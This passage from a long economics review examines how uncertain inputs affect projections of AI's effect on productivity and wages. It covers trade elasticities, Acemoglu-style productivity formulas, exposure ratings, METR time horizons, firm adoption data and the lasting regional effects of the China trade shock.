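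If the elasticity is low, foreigners buy more of a country's exports only after a large price cut, so a country that has to export more to pay for extra imports loses through lower export prices. If the elasticity is high, buyers change suppliers readily, and some switch from cheaper suppliers outside a trade agreement to more expensive ones inside it because the tariff no longer applies to them, which economists call trade diversion. Hertel and colleagues simulated free trade across the Americas, with Chile dropping its 8 per cent tariff on machinery from the region but keeping it for everyone else. Chile bought $450 million more machinery from the United States and $284 million less from the European Union. The extra American imports brought a gain of $18 million, but the fall in European imports cost Chile $23 million because it had collected the tariff on those machines.

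### Forty trade elasticities with margins of error

Trade models usually need two elasticities for each good, one between home-made and imported versions and one between imports from different countries. *In Search of the Armington Elasticity* (Feenstra, Luck and colleagues, 2014) estimated both from detailed US data. It found no significant difference between the two for up to half of the goods, and a significantly lower home–import elasticity for the rest. The version published in 2018 gives different proportions but also notes that estimates of the home–import elasticity are often lower.

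Elasticity estimates also depend on the method used. Many economists have compared prices and import volumes over time, and Hertel and colleagues explain why this tends to produce elasticities that are too low. When a product gets better, its price and sales both rise, so buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Modellers have also applied estimates for broad groups of goods to narrow ones. But how easily buyers switch between two countries' rice may differ from how easily they switch between those countries' farm products as a whole.

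Hertel and colleagues estimated the elasticity between import sources for 40 groups of goods by comparing countries instead of years. For example, if a Brazilian product costs more to ship to the United States than to Argentina, and tariffs differ too, the two countries pay different prices for it. The effect of such price differences on how much each country buys gives the elasticity, after allowing for distance, language and shared borders. The data were 187,000 observations on the imports of seven countries. Some of the results are below, beside the values in the GTAP database of the time.

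| Goods | Old GTAP value | New estimate | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 5.6 | 34.4 | 14.3 | 8 |
| Wheat | 4.4 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 32 |
| Machinery and equipment | 5.6 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 44,386 |
| Chemicals, rubber and plastics | 3.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 61,603 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 10.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 2,238 |
| Other minerals | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1,584 |

The average rose only from 5.3 to 7.0, but individual values changed a great deal. The old values came from a literature survey and some original estimates for one country, New Zealand, and were the same for all crops.

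### From uncertain elasticities to uncertain results

Hertel and colleagues then used the standard errors to estimate the uncertainty in the projected effects of free trade in the Americas, through systematic sensitivity analysis. In this method, the modeller gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value, solves the model for different combinations of values, and reports the spread of the results. Drawing the combinations at random can require thousands of solutions, but Gaussian quadrature selects them so that only a few are needed.

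Suppose the elasticity in the tariff example is 7, with a standard deviation of 2. Solving the example at 5 and at 9 gives import growth of 61 and 136 per cent. The average is 98 per cent, and thousands of random draws from a normal distribution would give the same average. Solving the example only at 7 gives 95 per cent.

With the new elasticities, nine of the 13 countries and regions in the proposed free trade area gained at a 95 per cent confidence level. Argentina and a group of small South American economies lost. For Mexico and Colombia, the overall effect could be either a gain or a loss, because each gained from using resources more efficiently but lost almost as much from worse export and import prices.

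The old and new elasticities gave significantly different welfare results for 11 of the model's 17 regions. No region switched from a gain to a loss, but the new elasticities cut Mexico's gain from $1,568 million to $78 million and Canada's from $1,215 million to $167 million. The 95 per cent interval for Mexico's new result runs from about −$120 million to $275 million, far below the old figure. Replacing one set of published elasticities with another therefore changed the result by much more than the measured error in the new set would.

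National totals were more certain than industry results. For Chile, the standard deviation of the projected change in total imports was about 1 per cent of the change, but the average for individual industries was 17 per cent. In every region, Hertel and colleagues were confident about the direction of change in unskilled employment in at least three quarters of industries, but for processed rice they were confident in only about a third of regions.

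These intervals understate even the uncertainty about the elasticities. Hertel and colleagues treated the errors for different goods as independent, so an overestimate for steel can offset an underestimate for textiles. If the estimation method made every elasticity too high, the errors would not offset each other. Hertel and colleagues also set each elasticity between domestic and imported goods at half the matching elasticity between import sources. Feenstra and colleagues' results support this common rule of thumb for some goods at most.

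Sensitivity analysis also leaves the model's equations unchanged, so varying the elasticities would not have alerted the NAFTA modellers to trade in products that nobody had imported before. It also doesn't cover the closure rule or the size of the shock unless the modeller varies those too. Hertel and colleagues accept that their intervals are "on the narrow side" for this reason. Governments never concluded the agreement they modelled, so nobody can check the intervals against an outcome.

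### The elasticity at which AI lowers wages

For AI, the elasticity that matters most to workers is the one between labour and AI itself. Consider an economy in which ordinary capital K works with a combined input Z, which consists of labour L and AI:

output = K^a × Z^(1 − a)

The exponent a is capital's share of income, and s is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI within Z. In a competitive labour market, the wage equals the output that one more hour of work adds. That is the product of two things:

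- the output added by one more unit of Z, which is proportional to (K/Z)^a
- the amount of Z added by one more hour of work, which is proportional to (Z/L)^(1/s)

More AI raises Z. The first term then falls, because the same buildings and machines have to serve more labour and AI. The second term rises, because human work becomes scarce relative to AI, but it rises only a little if AI is a close substitute for people. Multiplying the two gives:

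wage = constant × K^a × L^(−1/s) × Z^(1/s − a)

If capital and hours of work stay fixed, each 1 per cent rise in Z changes the wage by about (1/s − a) per cent. AI therefore lowers wages only if s is greater than 1/a, which is 3 when capital receives a third of income. If investors add capital until its return is back at its original level, K grows at the same rate as Z. The first term then stays constant, and wages rise for any finite s.

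The table shows the effects of a 10 per cent rise in Z when a is one third. The last column gives the proportional change in the labour share, so a fall of 4.7 per cent would take it from 60 to about 57 per cent of income.

| Elasticity between labour and AI (s) | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, return on capital fixed | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +17.2% | +21.0% | +10.0% |
| 1 | +6.6% | +10.0% | 0 |
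| 2 | +1.6% | +4.9% | −4.7% |
| 3 | 0 | +3.2% | −6.2% |
| 5 | −1.3% | +1.9% | −7.3% |
| 10 | −2.2% | +1.0% | −8.2% |

The labour share of income falls whenever s is above 1, and by the same amount under either assumption about capital. When s is between 1 and 3, AI raises pay but lowers the labour share.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives the same threshold in a larger model in which households also choose how many children to have and how much to save for retirement. With capital's share at 0.33, the threshold is about 3.03, and Yango sets s to 2. AI provides about a fifth of the combined input Z, so 10 per cent more AI raises Z by about 2 per cent. Output then rises by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, while the labour share falls by 1 per cent.

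Yango concludes that AI would lower wages only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI were implausibly high. Yango notes that direct estimates of this elasticity are scarce and relies instead on estimates for labour and ordinary capital, most of which lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with a few as high as 1.3.

Those estimates can also be turned against the conclusion. The production function above assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between ordinary capital and the combined input. Yango shows that, for other values, the threshold becomes:

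threshold for s = elasticity between capital and Z ÷ capital's share of income

If the elasticity between capital and Z is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Yango cites, the threshold drops to about 1.5. Yango's value for s would then be high enough for AI to lower wages, but if s were also 0.5, wages would rise. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how much more easily firms can replace workers with AI than with ordinary capital, and estimates for ordinary capital don't measure that.

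Even a low elasticity would not guarantee higher wages. The formula assumes that the amount or quality of AI increases while each input's weight in production stays the same. When AI becomes able to do tasks that previously needed people, the weights change too. In Korinek and Suh's model, the elasticity between tasks is only 0.5, yet wages fall by almost two thirds when machines take over more tasks and the capital stock stays fixed.

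### A falling labour share and rising pay

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue from historical data in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a lower labour share would probably raise wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the share by 1 per cent and raises output per hour by more than that, the average wage rises.

A production function fitted to US data for 1954–2019 and to data for 11 other industrialised countries from 1995 to about 2021 gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the others. These estimates imply that a falling labour share would raise average wages in all 12 countries. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall would raise them by 2.4 per cent, and the decline since 1954 accounts for about 16 per cent of real wage growth.

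These figures depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. With an elasticity of exactly 1, close to their US estimate, their equation becomes:

output per hour = constant × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour share)

The calculation holds the equation's constant fixed when the labour share changes. Suppose the share is 60 per cent and there is $200 of capital for every hour worked. If the share falls by 1 per cent, the equation gives a wage increase of about 2.2 per cent, close to the paper's own result. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, capital per hour is 0.2, and the equation gives a wage cut of about 2 per cent. A real effect cannot depend on the choice of units, so the calculation is weak evidence about how AI will affect pay.

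The table above also shows wages rising while the labour share falls, so the general point still holds. Autor and Kausik add that it applies only in competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall too if the labour share fell because firms gained market power.

### The spread of gains across tasks

Firms in Lennox and Dixon's model choose the cheapest way to do each task, so the model does not require a single elasticity between labour and AI. How readily firms replace people depends on how AI's productivity gains vary from task to task. Exposure scores determine how many tasks AI can help with, and the parameter α determines how large the gains are.

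The table applies their formula to an occupation with the average augmentation score, assuming that AI services are free and that firms can use AI only to assist workers. In all three rows, AI makes workers more productive on 63.8 per cent of tasks.

| α | Tasks on which AI at least doubles productivity | Average gain on tasks where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (thin tail) | 0.8% | 21% |
| 5 (main run) | 3% | 32% |
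| 3 (fat tail) | 12% | 66% |

In the full model, lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the GDP gain but raises the share of tasks that use AI only from 49 to 60 per cent. Most of the extra output must therefore come from larger gains per task and the investment that follows, so a forecaster could predict AI adoption accurately and still be wrong about the GDP gain by a factor of two.

Another parameter, θ, sets how closely a task's gain from augmentation (assisting workers) is related to its gain from automation (replacing them). In the main run, if one task in an occupation gains more than another from augmentation, there is an 80 per cent chance that it also gains more from automation. Raising that chance to 90 per cent substantially reduces the GDP gain, because firms then have fewer tasks on which one method works well and the other doesn't. It also cuts the automated share of tasks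 from 9.1 to 4.9 per cent, while lowering the chance to 70 per cent raises that share to 12.5 per cent.

Changing α makes the gains and losses of nearly all occupations larger or smaller together, while changing θ also alters which occupations gain or lose most. The ranking of occupations is therefore fairly robust to errors in α but less so to errors in θ.

Conventional elasticities seem to matter much less. Lennox and Dixon raised the elasticities between tasks, and between tasks and other capital, from 0.25 to 0.75, which changed the GDP gain by only 2.6 percentage points. But in their model, much of the substitution between people and machines depends on α and θ. When automation becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to augmentation, the ratio of automated to augmented tasks rises by about 13 per cent, because the exponent on relative cost is α × θ, or 12.5. The conventional elasticities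 do not control this very strong response. A small effect on GDP also doesn't imply a small effect on pay, as the two-input calibration example showed.

Some of the model's other elasticities stay the same in every run. Lennox and Dixon use an Armington elasticity of 2 for all goods and warn that this may affect the results for machinery. Halving Hertel and colleagues' estimate for machinery, following the usual rule of thumb, would give about 4. Value added in Australian machinery manufacturing more than doubles in the main run, and about 15 percentage points of that growth come from final buyers switching from imported to Australian machines. A higher elasticity would probably make that switch larger. How strongly workers respond to pay when choosing an occupation is also the same in every run, and it affects how unevenly wages grow.

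### What could pin the numbers down

Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that their values of α and θ have only a "limited empirical basis". The exposure agency observed an overlap between the two kinds of task, which supports a positive link but not a particular value of θ.

Workplace experiments offer a rough check on α. The OECD's economists settled on an average gain of 30 per cent per task, close to the 32 per cent implied by an α of 5. The highest gain among those experiments, 56 per cent, is below the average implied by an α of 3. So the main run looks reasonable for the AI that the experiments tested, but the projection is for AI about two decades from now. Researchers also tend to run experiments on tasks where they expect AI to help, and a few tasks cannot show how common very large gains are. Measuring the gains on a random sample of tasks in many occupations, including tasks where AI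 turns out to be useless, would give better evidence.

To measure the elasticity between labour and AI directly, economists would need to find firms that pay different prices for AI for reasons unrelated to how much they want it, and compare how many people those firms employ. Hertel and colleagues used freight costs as a similar source of price differences.

Until such data exist, modellers will keep borrowing elasticities from older technology. This is partly justified, because AI runs on equipment that already forms part of the capital stock, and firms still have to reorganise their work before AI can replace people, as they did with earlier machines. But ordinary capital also includes offices and lorries, which firms do not buy to replace clerks. Older estimates also mostly describe how firms respond to modest price changes when they already know what the machines can do. According to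 research that Lennox and Dixon cite, better algorithms alone have cut the cost of running AI on benchmark tests to roughly a third of its previous level each year. An elasticity estimated from much smaller price changes may not hold for a fall of that size. Borrowed values are therefore more useful for projecting the effects of AI as an office tool over the next few years than for projections in which AI can do most of an occupation's work.

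Lennox and Dixon ran nine alternatives without attaching probabilities to them, so their range of 18.3 to 45.9 per cent for the GDP gain is not a confidence interval. They also did not combine the assumptions that raise the gain most. Combining a fat tail with a weak link between augmentation and automation would presumably raise the gain above 45.9 per cent. A systematic sensitivity analysis would include such combinations, but it would need a probability distribution for α, and the evidence is barely enough to choose a central value.

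## Whether anyone can supply the model with the right technology forecast

A CGE model takes its technology forecast as an input. Even in Lennox and Dixon's model, where costs determine how many tasks firms automate, someone must first assume how productive AI will be at those tasks. An error in that assumption affects every result, however good the elasticities and closure rules are. The best evidence on how much such errors matter comes from a test on older technology, in which two modellers forecast a past period using only the data available at its start.

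### A forecast from 1998

In *Forecasting with a CGE model*, Dixon and Rimmer (2009) tested USAGE, a dynamic model of the US economy that they developed with the US International Trade Commission. They used it to forecast the output of 503 goods and services in 2005, using only information available in 1998.

As in their check against history, Dixon and Rimmer first made the model reproduce the data for 1992–98 and recorded the changes in technology and tastes this required. For example, changes in prices and incomes could not fully explain Americans' move away from newspapers and bowling and toward cable television. Dixon and Rimmer assumed that these trends in technology and tastes would continue until 2005, along with the trends in foreign demand and import prices. For GDP, investment and other national totals, they used official forecasts from 1998.

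The model's average error was 18.9 per cent of a product's actual output in 2005. That is large for a period in which GDP grew by 21.6 per cent, but growth varied widely across products, from −66 per cent for slippers to 218 per cent for computer peripherals. The model's error was 42 per cent smaller than the average error of about 33 per cent from extending each product's own 1992–98 trend.

The forecasts for railway equipment show where the improvement came from. Railways had been investing heavily, and the trend pointed to a further 90 per cent rise in equipment output. In the model, the railways entered 1998 with plenty of equipment and a low return on it, so they bought little more. The model's forecast was growth of 1.5 per cent, but output fell by 9.3 per cent.

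The worst forecast was for asbestos products. The figures for 1992–98 implied that makers of cars and aircraft were using more asbestos per unit of output, and Dixon and Rimmer projected this trend forward. They forecast that production of asbestos products would rise by 51 per cent, but it fell by 40 per cent. They admit that the fall in manufacturers' use of asbestos was almost certainly foreseeable even in 1998.

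Dixon and Rimmer then replaced their assumptions with what actually happened, one group at a time. They did this in two different orders:

| Inputs corrected | Average error, trade corrected first | Average error, technology and tastes corrected first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| National totals and energy | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| One more group | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Both groups | 4.6% | 4.6% |

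In either order, wrong assumptions about technology and tastes account for 6 or 7 points of the error, a little over a third of the total. Trade accounts for about as much.

The table is weaker evidence about the quality of the model's equations, because Dixon and Rimmer got the "actual" changes in technology by fitting the model to the data for 1998–2005. Those changes therefore also absorb any faults in the equations. If every remaining input is corrected as well, the error falls to zero by construction.

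The GDP forecast used in USAGE came from official forecasters, who expected growth of 15.4 per cent. Dixon and Rimmer let economy-wide productivity adjust until the model matched that figure. GDP actually grew by 21.6 per cent, even though employment and the capital stock both grew by less than the forecasters expected, so the whole error was in productivity. If labour has a weight of 60 per cent, as in the earlier examples, the official forecasts imply that productivity would rise by little more than 1 per cent in seven years, but it rose by about 8 per cent. American firms were putting computers and the internet to use during those years.

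Correcting the forecasts for GDP, the other national totals and energy reduced the average error for individual products by only 1.2 points. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about total growth and still have a useful idea of which industries will grow.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Dixon and Rimmer had six years of data from which to extract a trend. Generative AI has hardly any comparable history, so economists build its productivity gain from separate pieces of evidence. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, according to which the economy's productivity gain equals the share of activity affected multiplied by the average cost saving. If a task makes up 5 per cent of all costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 per cent more with the same inputs. The full sum has four factors:

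TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those on which AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour share in those tasks

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 per cent

These values come from the 2024 version of the paper. The estimated gain in the published version is 0.66 per cent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula as Acemoglu, but its estimate is almost ten times as large. The OECD's economists use a similar formula and also get a much larger estimate than Acemoglu's. The table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time until they match those in each of the other studies. The OECD figures vary by country, so the last row uses an exposure of 50 per cent as an example.

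| Change | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Towards Aghion and Bunel** | | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.199 | 0.60 | 2.1% |
| Share on which AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 6.8% |
| **Towards the OECD** | | | 0.7% |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 1 (not used) | 1.2% |
| Saving per task | 0.27 | 0.30 | 1.4% |
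| Share in use | 0.23 | 0.40 | 2.4% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.199 | 0.50 | 6.0% |

The OECD's final figure is 0.6 points a year, the top of the range in *Miracle or Myth?*. It is close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, but partly by chance, because differences in their assumptions offset each other. Aghion and Bunel assume that firms use AI on more tasks but save less on each. After adjusting for the labour share, they put the saving at 23 per cent of a task's cost, compared with the OECD's 30 per cent.

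The labour share matters because it is unclear whether a faster worker saves only wages or other costs too. Acemoglu counts only wages. The OECD's economists argue that someone who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk, so they apply the 30 per cent to all costs. That is plausible if the office's staff take on more work, but less so if the desk stands empty. Multiplying by the labour share of 0.57 would cut the OECD's 6.0 per cent to 3.4.

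Acemoglu's 23 per cent figure for profitability is the weakest of the four numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of visual tasks American firms could save money by automating at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast of generative AI assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel read the study's scenarios as showing that the share would reach about 50 per cent after a decade if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halved every year.

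Prices have since fallen faster than that. Filippucci and colleagues report that the cost of AI models, adjusted for quality, fell by about 80 per cent in two years, which works out at 55 per cent a year. With 80 per cent of exposed tasks profitable, Aghion and Bunel's total would be 10.9 per cent instead of 6.8. But firms also have to pay to prepare data, train staff and reorganise work, and those costs don't fall at the same rate.

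Economists have good experiments on savings per task, but they disagree much less about this number than about exposure or profitability. Acemoglu left out an experiment in which programmers with AI worked 56 per cent faster because he considered the task too narrow, while Aghion and Bunel included it. Their plausible range for the saving is 27 to 40 per cent, compared with 18.5 to 68 per cent for exposure and 23 to 80 per cent for profitability.

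The formula also can't reliably forecast very fast growth. Even if AI were profitable on every task in the economy, Aghion and Bunel's saving would raise productivity by 23 per cent over ten years, or about 2 per cent a year. Growth like that in GATE requires much larger savings per task, but Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes from the start that AI will have fairly modest effects.

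### The same few numbers

Several projections share inputs, as Cunningham's list shows. An IMF study of Europe uses Acemoglu's values for exposure, profitability and savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same 23 per cent for profitability. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements ran an equilibrium model in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a figure they took from earlier estimates, including one by Goldman Sachs. The WTO takes its average gain from Aghion and Bunel.

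Two of these projections may agree only because they are based on the same source. A new study of when AI is profitable could change several of them at once.

### How economists rate exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For the most widely used version, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors had people rate work activities, and the language model GPT-4 rate tasks, on whether AI would make the work at least 50 per cent faster. One set of ratings covers language models alone, as of 2023, and another adds software built on top of them.

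Filippucci and colleagues chose the human ratings because GPT-4's were less robust and depended somewhat on the wording of the prompt. Other studies rely on GPT-4, including research for the European Central Bank that used it to analyse 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations.

Researchers must make further choices to turn ratings into a share of the economy. Acemoglu uses Eloundou's work to estimate US exposure at about 20 per cent. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and 42 per cent of jobs meet that test. It estimates that 40 per cent of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Across the OECD and G20 countries, Filippucci and colleagues estimate exposure at 20 to 40 per cent for language models alone and about 30 to 60 per cent with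 the additional software.

Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent figure comes from a study that rates the abilities a job requires rather than the tasks it involves. A job that needs a lot of reading and reasoning can score highly even if AI could do few of its tasks.

The ratings also fit poorly with the experiments that economists combine them with. A task counts as exposed only if the raters expect AI to make it at least 50 per cent faster, yet the OECD assumes an average gain of 30 per cent on exposed tasks. The raters may have been too optimistic, but the threshold also excludes tasks that AI would speed up by 20 or 30 per cent, and those could add up to a large gain.

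Raters judge whether AI could help with a task from a description such as "prepare financial reports". They don't have to try the task, and they don't know how good the firm's records are or who is liable for a mistake. The ratings leave out cost, regulation and whether customers would accept the result. They treat each task separately, although a worker may spend much of the day deciding what to do next. They also cover only tasks people already do. The OECD's version also excludes robots, so it would miss most of AI's effect on manual work if robots improved quickly.

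One alternative is to look at what people use AI for. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic used the same accounting framework with data on the use of Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Records of use are better evidence than guesses based on job descriptions, but people tend to use AI for tasks where they expect it to help, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

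### What AI could do by late 2026

Most of these projections use ratings that describe the language models of 2023. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

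No formula converts a time horizon into an exposure score. Given the progress, a new rating of computer work would very likely be higher than in 2023, but METR's tasks are far from representative of the whole economy. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

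These results fit Acemoglu's 2024 distinction between tasks with clear measures of success and tasks that depend on context and judgement. Assuming smaller gains on the second kind lowered his ten-year estimate from 0.71 to 0.53 per cent. AI is weaker at judgement, as he expected, although METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

METR's trend may overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from that trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

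A 33-fold gap matters less for a ten-year forecast than its size suggests if performance in companies improves at the same rate as METR's measure, because companies would then be five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, the delay will be much longer.

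The speed of progress on METR's tasks is more certain than the level of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

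### Adoption and the gains so far

Better AI raises productivity only where firms use it. According to Filippucci and colleagues, about 14 per cent of European firms used AI for any purpose in 2024, but only 3 per cent used it in their core business. For American firms, the figures were about 9 and 4 per cent. An economist modelling Europe would therefore start from an adoption rate almost five times as high with the broad measure as with the narrow one.

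Adoption grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both places. If it continues along the usual S-shaped curve, about 60 per cent of firms will use AI within ten years, as in the OECD's fast scenario. Filippucci and colleagues nevertheless use 40 per cent in their central scenario, because using AI in core work still requires large investments in data, skills and reorganisation. Compared with that scenario, income gains are about 50 per cent larger with fast adoption and 40 per cent smaller with slow adoption.

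An earlier study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, projected that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. The range runs from slow adoption of AI with 2023 capabilities to fast adoption of more capable AI.

Electricity shows why reorganisation can take so long. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with one central shaft driving all the machines. Productivity rose only about thirty years after the technology appeared, once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. AI needs no new building, so firms may adapt faster, but they still have to change who does what.

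Productivity gains measured in firms are smaller than those in experiments. Lennox and Dixon cite a 2026 study by Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors in which AI raised productivity by 4 per cent on average in EU firms that adopted it. Under the OECD's assumptions, a firm with half its tasks exposed to AI would gain 15 per cent. The comparison is rough, since some adopters may use AI only a little and firms may need years to get the full benefit, but it suggests that multiplying an experimental gain by an exposure score overstates what firms gain at first.

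Gains of this size would be hard to see in national statistics. If a fifth of European firms used AI in 2025 and each became 4 per cent more productive, total productivity would rise by about 0.8 per cent, assuming that adopters were of average size. Spread over several years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from other changes in productivity. Imas reviews the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and finds gains in many individual studies but no clear effect yet in the aggregate data.

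The lack of a clear effect so far is compatible with both Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, because with slow early adoption, most of either gain would come in later years. It is also poor evidence about the coming decade. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity growth later rose from 1.4 per cent a year in 1984–95 to 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, and official forecasters in 1998 missed most of the gain even though it had already begun.

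### Which inputs go out of date first

Exposure and profitability estimates go out of date fastest, and they contribute most to the disagreement. A 2023 exposure score and a profitability estimate based on 2023 prices are too old for a projection made in late 2026. Adoption also changes quickly, but statistical agencies survey it regularly. Estimating the saving per task requires new experiments with current models, especially models that carry out whole projects instead of assisting with a single step. The labour share and the tables of payments between industries change slowly, so using figures that are a few years old does less harm.

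Updating the OECD's input takes only a multiplication. In the earlier example, a 40-point rise in adoption gave an industry a 6 per cent gain. If new surveys pointed to a 55-point rise, the gain would be 8.3 per cent. If a new rating then raised exposure from 50 to 70 per cent, it would be 11.6 per cent. For the United States, where the equilibrium model changes the total only slightly, a reader could make this correction without solving the model again. Lennox and Dixon's results don't scale like this, because cheaper or better AI changes which tasks firms automate and how much capital they want. They would have to enter new scores and prices and solve the model again.

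Re-rating should also involve testing AI systems on the tasks. Researchers could draw a random sample of tasks from O*NET, give them to current systems with realistic documents and instructions, and have people who work in the relevant occupations judge the results. Repeating this every year would show how fast exposure is rising outside software, which METR's measure cannot do.

A modeller could use Dixon and Rimmer's method to check the finished forecast. This would mean feeding in recorded output and purchases for the years since 2022, solving for the change in technology in each industry, and seeing whether it was larger where AI exposure and adoption were high. Other causes would affect the result, and the asbestos forecast shows how misleading such a calculation can be for a single product. Dixon and Rimmer suggest showing preliminary forecasts to industry experts, who would probably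 have caught that mistake. The main obstacle is that the data arrive late. In March 2026 the OECD's team still had to use tables for 2019, because international tables for the years after the pandemic were not yet available.

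## Whether workers and wages adjust as the models assume

Most long-run CGE models assume that workers who lose their jobs find new ones. Economists long assumed much the same about workers displaced by imports. That assumption held up fairly well in Canada within about a decade of its 1989 trade agreement with the United States, but in American regions that competed with Chinese imports, adjustment was still incomplete almost two decades later.

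### American regions that competed with Chinese imports

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. Most economists expected the effects on American workers to be modest. They thought that if furniture factories in North Carolina closed, their workers would move to other industries and places, and the loss would be spread thinly across everyone with similar skills.

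Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China shock*, reported that wages and labour force participation stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least ten years in the areas most exposed to Chinese import competition. Two later studies extended the evidence to 2019.

These studies divide the United States into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They measure each zone's exposure by adding up the growth in Chinese imports across industries, giving more weight to industries that employ more local people. A zone with many furniture makers, for example, has high exposure. Imports from China can also grow because American demand rises, so the studies use China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's increasing capacity. They then compare changes in employment between zones with more and less exposure.

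*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed both places and individual workers from 2000. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

| Effect of extra exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
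| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults in work | −1.4 | about −1 |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 was about one in seven manufacturing workers. Jobs came back strongly after 2010, but the share of adults in work did not recover, because the working-age population grew too. Many of the new jobs went to immigrants and young people starting their first job. The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and well over half of the net growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

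People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 fared worse than the places they lived in. In more exposed zones, their employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower by 2010. It had mostly caught up by 2019, but fewer of them had moved into well-paid work, and those who had started on low pay did worst. The manufacturing workers in these zones were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to have a job in another commuting zone. Standard models of local labour markets assume that workers eventually leave a region that loses jobs, but these workers became less likely to leave.

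The import shock stopped growing around 2010, so it cannot explain why the damage lasted. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) find some evidence that the damage lasted because the worst-hit zones had few college graduates and depended on a narrow set of industries. Employment was also slow to recover in coal-mining regions after 1980 and in areas that the Great Recession hit hard. Slow recovery is therefore not limited to trade shocks, which makes it more relevant to AI.

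### From regional losses to a national total

A comparison between regions can't show how many jobs the whole country lost. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size, and employment falls by 3 per cent in the exposed one and by 1 per cent in the other. The gap is 2 percentage points. It would be the same if employment fell by 1 per cent in the exposed region and rose by 1 per cent in the other, but then the country would have lost no jobs overall.

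The national figures are more controversial than the regional ones because deriving them from regional differences requires an assumption about how the shock affected regions with no exposure. In the 2021 study, Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition cut the national share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 per cent of the actual decline. In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the overall decline in American manufacturing the China shock explains, but did not dispute the lasting harm to the most exposed communities.

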